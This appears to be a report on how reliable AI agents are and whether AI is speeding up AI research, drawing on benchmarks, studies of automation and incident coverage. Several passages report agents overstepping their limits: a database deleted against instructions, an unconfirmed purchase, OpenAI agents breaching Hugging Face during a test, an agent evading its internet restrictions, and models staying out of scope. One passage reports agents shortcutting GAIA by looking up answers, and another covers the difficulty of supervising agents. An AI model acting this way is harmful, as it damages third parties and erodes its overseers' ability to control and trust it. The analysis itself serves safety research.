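Some of the improvement in calibration may also be a by-product of accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues found severe overconfidence in all the agents on τ-bench. An agent that claimed 90% confidence after every task would score about 0.31 for calibration at Haiku's accuracy and 0.90 at GPT-5.5's. Haiku actually scored 0.33 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.89. GPT-5.5 could have got most of its gain there by succeeding more often, without becoming better at judging itself. This explanation doesn't work on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 scored 0.88 but would have scored only 0.73 with constant confidence of 90%.

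For someone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised, discrimination is more useful than calibration. An agent that reports 80% confidence on every task and completes 80% of them is well calibrated, but its confidence gives no warning of which tasks will fail. If an agent's confidence is lower on the tasks it is likely to fail, it can pass those to a person and do the rest. GPT-5.5 was much better than Haiku at discrimination on τ-bench but hardly better on GAIA. Across all the models, discrimination on GAIA did not clearly improve, and it got worse in some recent ones.

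The study covers only two benchmarks, each with one scaffold, and its newest models came out before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5. The researchers corrected their consistency formula after outside readers found a mistake. The earlier version gave zero to every task with mixed results, so four successes in five attempts counted no more than three. The researchers say the general trend still holds in the final version.

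### Breaking the rules of the job

An agent could be perfectly accurate and still break the rules. For example, it could pay every customer the right refund without checking anyone's identity. Rabanser and colleagues mention a real case in which an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions not to. In another, OpenAI's agent Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

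The results for rule-following are nonetheless the most encouraging in the study. On τ-bench, an AI judge read each attempt's record and checked it for breaches such as a wrong charge, an unauthorised change or a skipped identity check. It found at least one breach in 64% of Haiku's attempts and 6.4% of GPT-5.5's, a tenfold reduction, or one nine. The researchers suspect that developers trained recent models specifically to follow rules, but developers don't publish enough about their training to confirm this.

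The breaches that remained were nearly as serious as before. On a scale where a minor breach counts as 0.25 and the most serious as 1, Haiku's breaches averaged 0.7 and GPT-5.5's averaged 0.6, though GPT-5.5 committed so few that its average is uncertain. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common kind for all models. It is unclear whether the rate is still falling. Princeton's *GPT-5.2* gives a rate of 5.1% for that earlier model, slightly lower than GPT-5.5's, but one or two attempts could account for the difference.

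A test of 26 tasks, each run five times, is too small to show that serious breaches are rare enough for unsupervised work. Even 130 attempts without a breach would show only that the rate is probably below 2.3%, by the same calculation that Kalra and Paddock used for driverless cars. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 attempts without a breach.

The score also covers only the rules that testers think to list. When Rabanser and colleagues checked their GAIA experiments, they found many cases of agents looking up the answers online instead of working them out. They blocked this before producing the final results. But their published rules for GAIA cover personal data, false statements and harmful code, so an agent could look up an answer without breaking any of them.

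### The supervisor's difficulty

Employers can keep a person in charge of an agent that is not reliable enough to work alone. But better automation can make that person worse at the job. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in factories more than 40 years ago.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes plants where automatic systems controlled a continuous industrial process and an operator took over when something went wrong. Designers often saw operators as unreliable and tried to eliminate them, but still left them the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. Automating the easy parts of the work could make the hard parts harder, because operators lose skills they don't use. An experienced operator adjusts a process smoothly with a few actions, but after months of watching a screen may push it back and forth around its target, like a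 beginner. Operators also take over mostly when something is wrong, which is when they need more skill than usual.

Operators also lose track of what the process is doing. Bainbridge noted that people who controlled a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for its current state. Someone who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system must act with very little of this knowledge.

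Watching for rare faults is difficult. Vigilance experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. An alarm can detect faults, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers sometimes made operators write down the readings to keep them alert, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control may also hide a fault by compensating for it until it is too late to save the process.

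Bainbridge concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task" when a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than people. The computer works faster and takes more into account than the operator, who therefore has no good way to check its decisions.

In *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, called this problem the automation conundrum. She argued that as engineers add automation to a system and make it more dependable, the people overseeing it become less aware of what is happening and less able to take control when needed.

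When a supervisor loses practice at catching failures, this can offset improvements in the machine. Suppose a machine fails in 1% of cases and its supervisor catches nine failures out of ten, so 0.1% of cases go wrong. Engineers then cut the machine's failure rate to 0.1%. If the supervisor is as alert as before, only 0.01% of cases go wrong. If the supervisor has lost practice and catches half the failures, 0.05% of cases go wrong, so the tenfold improvement in the machine has only halved the harm. If the supervisor catches nothing, 0.1% of cases go wrong, the same as before the improvement.

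The conundrum is new by the test of whether a competent person would have met the problem before the machine arrived, because an operator who runs a plant by hand all day doesn't lose the skill of running it. But it is an obstacle to sharing a job between a person and a machine, not to full autonomy. In the example, the supervisor adds one nine of reliability. A machine that improves by one nine can work alone as safely as the pair did before, and any further improvement makes it safer than they were.

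The hard period comes before that point, when the machine still needs a supervisor, but so rarely that the supervisor loses practice. Bainbridge proposed several remedies. Operators could control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Where stopping is cheap and safe, the system could shut itself down. Where failures happen too fast for a person to respond, engineers should build a reliable automatic response. If they cannot, and a failure would be unacceptable, they should not build the plant. She also suggested that the most successful systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least experience.

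Software agents also make supervision harder because many can work at once. Waymo already has a version of this problem when many cars request help from its remote staff at the same time. A person who supervises hundreds of agents cannot read everything they do, let alone judge it in time to stop them.

### The Hugging Face attack

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's independent investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored, rather than to steal its answers.

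Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company found on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible. Reading the agents' messages and files as they appeared would have taken almost 1,200 hours at one minute each, so about 16 people would have had to read without a break for the whole three days.

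Anthropic had the same problem as OpenAI. Anadolu Agency reported at the end of July that Anthropic's Claude models had breached three real organisations during badly configured cybersecurity tests, the earliest in April. In September Reuters reported that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

These agents were taking a cybersecurity test that involved attacking computers, and they went wrong by attacking computers outside the test. An agent that answers customers isn't assigned to attack anything, so the incidents are poor evidence of how often it would do something similar. They do show that many agents together can do serious damage that nobody asked for, and that the company running them may be slow to find out.

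### How often agents go out of scope

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how often agents completed attacks that nobody had requested, on simulated targets outside their assignment. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did this in 29.2% of runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, did so in 6.3%. AISI had switched off OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards for the Astra test, so 29.2% is not an estimate of how often the public product would do this.

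The newer model's rate is more than four times as high, but it may not be more inclined to exceed its instructions, because AISI counted only completed attacks and completing one takes skill. If both models had tried in 30% of runs, Sol would have succeeded in about a fifth of its attempts and Astra in nearly all. The figures would also fit the newer model trying more often. In either case, the more capable model completed more unauthorised attacks, whereas the objection about capability would predict fewer failures.

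Agents broke fewer rules in ordinary customer service over the same period, but that was a different kind of test. On τ-bench the rules were explicit, the tasks were routine and the agent could do little beyond changing bookings and payments. In AISI's test the agent had a difficult goal and could pursue it in ways that nobody had asked for. Developers can train a model to check a customer's identity by giving it many examples, but they cannot list every action that a capable agent might think of.

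Rabanser and colleagues calculate risk by multiplying the probability of a breach by its average severity. By that measure, an agent that breaks rules a tenth as often but does a hundred times as much damage each time poses ten times the risk. No published figures show whether agents' breaches have become rarer but more harmful overall in this way. The τ-bench scores cover only damage to one simulated airline, and nobody has reported how often agents exceed their permissions in ordinary use.

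### Pauses and a shelved model

The incidents soon delayed the companies' work. Axios reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused some training of its newest models for two weeks. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped outside cybersecurity tests and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

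On 20 September another OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents during the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

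A few days later, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. In the freelance test, by contrast, agents failed because they could not do the work.

The companies also agreed to more outside scrutiny. In September Anthropic committed to letting independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. On 29 September six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and external auditors, but it has no legal force. These measures may help catch unauthorised actions sooner, but because they add supervision, they make agents safer to use without making them more autonomous.

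Epoch AI's November tests of a later OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, measured the quality of its work, not whether it stays within its permissions more reliably than GPT-6.1 Astra. The best evidence on that would come from repeating a test like AISI's on each new model, with the same targets and safeguards.

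## AI research: whether discoveries get harder faster than machines help

Better AI models have driven much of the recent progress in translation, household robots, software and office work. The speed of further progress depends partly on AI research, and until recently people did almost all of it. As AI systems take over more of this research, each generation of models can help build the next, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

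But discoveries may get harder to make. The economist Noah Smith wrote on his blog Noahpinion, in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, that the central question is whether ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them.

### Eighteen times the researchers

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) split growth in various industries, products and firms into the effective number of researchers and research productivity, the growth each researcher produces. They found that the effective number of researchers had risen substantially while research productivity had fallen sharply. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of computer chip density. Each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas*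 (2017), which covered an earlier version of the paper, put the decline in the semiconductor industry's research productivity at about 6.8% a year, a rate that halves productivity roughly every ten years.

Whether this means that the problems got harder depends on how progress is measured. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on the earlier version, objects to treating exponential growth as normal. After 25 doublings, chips were over 30 million times as dense as at the start, and the last doubling added as much density as all the earlier ones together. There were 18 times as many researchers by then, but each was adding nearly a million times as much density as a researcher during the first doubling. Research productivity fell only when measured as percentage growth per researcher.

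### Chollet's linear progress

François Chollet, creator of the Keras programming library and later the ARC puzzles, argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion is impossible. Crivello, in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, quotes him as saying that self-improving systems run into bottlenecks, diminishing returns and counter-reactions, and so "tend to display linear or sigmoidal improvement" (a sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that levels off). Chollet's main example is civilisation, which has long used its discoveries to make further discoveries. He had earlier written, in *The Singularity is not coming*, that progress looked roughly linear in every scientific field he knew. In an interview, *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he said that when people improve one part of a system, another part becomes the bottleneck.

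Whether computer chess fits this pattern depends on how progress is measured. A chart published by Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, shows the Elo rating of chess programs rising in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years, while computing power and algorithmic efficiency grew exponentially. Elo is a logarithmic scale, so a straight line means exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. A player rated 100 points higher has an expected score of 64%, or odds of about 1.8 to 1, and every further 100 points multiplies the odds by 1.8 again. Linear progress in Elo was also enough for chess programs to overtake every human player, because the gap was finite.

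### How returns to research set the pace

Economists use a number called r to compare how fast discoveries get harder with how fast researchers get better. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Software efficiency doubles when engineers can train an equally capable model with half the computing power. In an example from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, efficiency quadruples when research inputs double, so r is 2.

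Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers. When software efficiency doubles, the same computers can do the work of twice as many AI researchers, so research proceeds twice as fast. But doubling efficiency requires multiplying cumulative effort by 2^(1/r), so each doubling also takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last. Dividing the extra work by the extra speed gives the change in the time per doubling:

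2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

| r | Work per doubling, compared with the last | Time per doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings, if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 times | 0.71 times | 3.3 years |
| 1.3 | 1.7 times | 0.85 times | 5.4 years |
| 1 | 2 times | the same | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 2.7 times | 1.35 times | about 53 years |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 2 times | 1,023 years |

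If r is above 1, the doublings come faster and faster. At 1.3, infinitely many would fit into seven years, so some physical limit would have to stop them before then. If r is below 1, the doublings slow down but never stop. At 0.5, software efficiency rises by the same amount every year, which is Chollet's linear progress.

In this model, each percentage point of improvement takes more work as cumulative effort grows, so research productivity falls whatever the value of r. The falling productivity that Bloom and colleagues found therefore doesn't show that r is below 1. In the semiconductor industry, research effort doubled about every ten years and chip density about every two, so r was around 5. If denser chips had automatically supplied proportionally more chip researchers, Moore's law would have sped up despite the 18-fold fall in productivity.

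### Estimates of r for AI

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* compares how fast AI software improves with how fast the number of human researchers in the field grows. It finds that software probably improves faster than research effort grows, which would put r, the ratio of the two rates, above 1.

The answer is less clear when computing power also counts as research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that when growth is steady, r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. It measures growth in effort as the average of growth in researchers and growth in computing power, weighted by spending. According to the published estimates it lists, staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year, the total stock of AI chips grew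 about 3.3-fold, and researchers' salaries made up around a third of the cost of developing models. If staff grew 2.5-fold a year and computing power made up the other two-thirds of the cost, research effort roughly tripled every year. The table combines that figure with five of the paper's listed estimates of software progress. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training a language model.

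| What the estimate covers | Yearly growth in software efficiency | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| Pretraining of the largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| Pretraining in general | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| All stages, 2025 estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| All stages, 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 |

The estimates fall on both sides of 1, so they don't show whether discoveries get harder faster than machines help. Cunningham and colleagues warn that nobody outside the companies knows how much computing power the companies have used to train models since 2024. They also found no data on how much computing power the companies use to run AI researchers.

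The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas are more sceptical. According to Smith's summary, they found that each unit of AI progress has cost more research spending than the last, and their model suggests that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. But the table of returns predicts a rising cost per unit of progress for every r, including 2, so the spending figures alone cannot rule out an acceleration.

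### Limits set by computing power

AI researchers also need computers for their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. If the supply of computers stays fixed, extra AI researchers may have to wait to run their experiments.

Suppose researchers account for a third of research effort and experiments for the rest. Doubling the number of AI researchers without running more experiments then raises total effort by only 26% (a factor of 2^(1/3)). Each doubling of software efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1/3) times as long as the last, which is about 1.35 when r is 1.3. Progress would slow about as much as it does at an r of 0.7 without the limit on experiments. It would accelerate only if r were above 3. However, more efficient software would loosen this limit by letting researchers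 run more experiments on the same computers, and companies can also buy more computers as better models earn them more money.

AI may also speed up only some parts of the research. Suppose training a model requires two processes that cost $50 million each. If AI makes the first process ten times cheaper, the total falls from $100 million to $55 million. Even if AI makes the first process free, the total is still $50 million. Cunningham and colleagues expect that this unevenness will probably cause growth spurts that stall unless AI begins to improve the slower part.

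Some algorithms may be close to their best possible efficiency. The forum post *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* gives the example of sorting a list, where the largest gains came between BubbleSort in 1956 and QuickSort in 1959, and later methods have improved only slightly on QuickSort. Commenters replied that much more efficient learning methods must be possible, because people learn from far less data than language models do. Progress so far shows no sign of a limit either. By one simple measure that Cunningham and colleagues use, the computing power needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 in seven years.

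The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research will soon speed up because it resembles mathematics, where AI improved very quickly. He says that in both fields AI can practise on problems whose answers a program can check, and much progress comes from persistence and from combining ideas from neighbouring areas. He estimates that an automated researcher would do about 50 times as much work per week as a person, because it would work roughly ten times as fast and never stop. But checking may be slower in AI research than in mathematics. A program can test within minutes whether new code runs faster, but researchers may need a long and expensive training run to find out whether a new model design is better. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with problems that can be checked quickly.

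### How much of the research AI does

According to Anthropic, its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) describes this measure as the share of work that AI systems completed with only general direction from people, and gives 1% for March. Both figures come from Anthropic, whose own models rated the work. Naam's *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* points out that Claude collaborated on or led over 90% of the tasks in Anthropic's data but completed none autonomously.

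Estimates of how much AI helps researchers vary widely because they measure different things. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's developers produced eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before coding agents, but the company called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. In a March survey of 130 Anthropic employees, the median estimate was a fourfold increase in output.

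METR (2026) calculated how much producing eight times as much code would raise the total output of a researcher who used to spend half the working day coding. In a standard economic model, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. If AI mostly speeds up the less important code, the factor is 2.3 to 2.7, and it is smaller if the new code is longer than necessary. In a separate METR (2026) survey, technical workers' median estimates were that they worked 3 times as fast but that their work was only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

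OpenAI's figures suggest that its models still need frequent help. Naam reports that, without human intervention, they completed 86% of research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Their 80% horizon, the task length at which they succeeded 80% of the time, was about 15 minutes, and the July result was similar to the average for January to July. In METR's tests on software tasks, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had an estimated 80% horizon of three hours. Naam concludes that real AI research is at least ten times harder for these models than benchmarks suggest.

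The difference in level is hard to dismiss, but the flat trend is weaker evidence because OpenAI's data come from its researchers' everyday work rather than a fixed set of tasks. If researchers gave better models harder tasks of the same length, the success rate could stay flat while the models improved.

Outside tests also suggest that agents struggle with open-ended research. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) reviews several benchmarks from across the sciences. Agents nearly matched experts on questions with fixed answers, but they completed few of the research projects they had to carry out from start to finish. Leading models also failed most of the research coding problems scientists had set. The review dates from July 2026, so it does not cover newer models such as GPT-6 Astra.

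### Has Anthropic's pace doubled?

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research considerably, but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below twofold and the company considered it plausible that the true speedup was above twofold. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

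METR published a broader investigation the same day, 5 November. Its staff had examined Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and interviewed about 15 employees. The main result, reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, was that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. It guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025.

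This is the strongest evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI research, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. The estimate also depends on when the analyst assumes the trend changed. *Over eight months of progress in two* reports that, in Anthropic's calculations for Mythos Preview, released in April, the pace had risen 1.86-fold if the trend changed with Claude Opus 4.5, but 4.28-fold if it changed with Opus 4.6, two months before Mythos Preview.

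Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the coming weeks.

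Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. Even if they were right, the company would not necessarily progress 12 times as fast, because experiments still take computing time and later discoveries may need more work than earlier ones. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

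Progress can also double in speed without being able to sustain itself. Anthropic's computing power and staff grew while its models improved, so Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress would still accelerate if those inputs stopped growing. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculate that for progress to keep accelerating, each additional point on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. From reported gains among engineers, they estimate that each point has raised productivity by about 9% since coding agents appeared. At 15 points a year, close to the recent pace, a 9% gain per point would multiply productivity 3.6-fold in a year, and a 15% gain about eightfold.

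On these figures, AI's effect on its own development would need to be about 1.7 times as strong to sustain an acceleration. Naam puts the shortfall at 5 to 10 times. Both calculations appeared before METR's November report. Cunningham and colleagues add that the effect has been growing. In a note for METR (2026), two of them called the paper's calibration "very loose" and wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

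### Discoveries that still need checking

Another difficulty, most visible in laboratory science, is that AI systems can now propose discoveries faster than scientists can verify them, according to Ferreira da Silva and colleagues. AI-designed antibody fragments and new uses for existing drugs have held up in laboratory tests, but people chose the problems and ran the physical experiments. As of July, the researchers knew of no AI system that had carried a genuinely new discovery from start to finish, including experimental confirmation.

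They also describe a correction to a well-known paper on automated materials discovery. The paper had presented certain compounds as new, but they were new only to the software that predicted them, and one had been in the training data. Scientists made such mistakes long before AI, but AI makes verification a bigger problem. If a laboratory can test ten ideas a week and an AI system proposes 100, the backlog grows by 90 a week. The laboratory will make discoveries faster only if the system gets better at choosing which ten to test, or if machines take over the testing.

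AI research has an advantage because many of its experiments run entirely on computers. AI could therefore improve rapidly at tasks that programs can check while its other skills lag behind. Cunningham and colleagues call the skills that help AI research "narrow" capabilities and those that raise output in the wider economy "broad" ones. In their model, narrow capabilities can accelerate even if broad ones do not, for example because there is too little training data for practical work. METR's finding of a doubled pace at Anthropic likewise comes mostly from tasks with clear answers.
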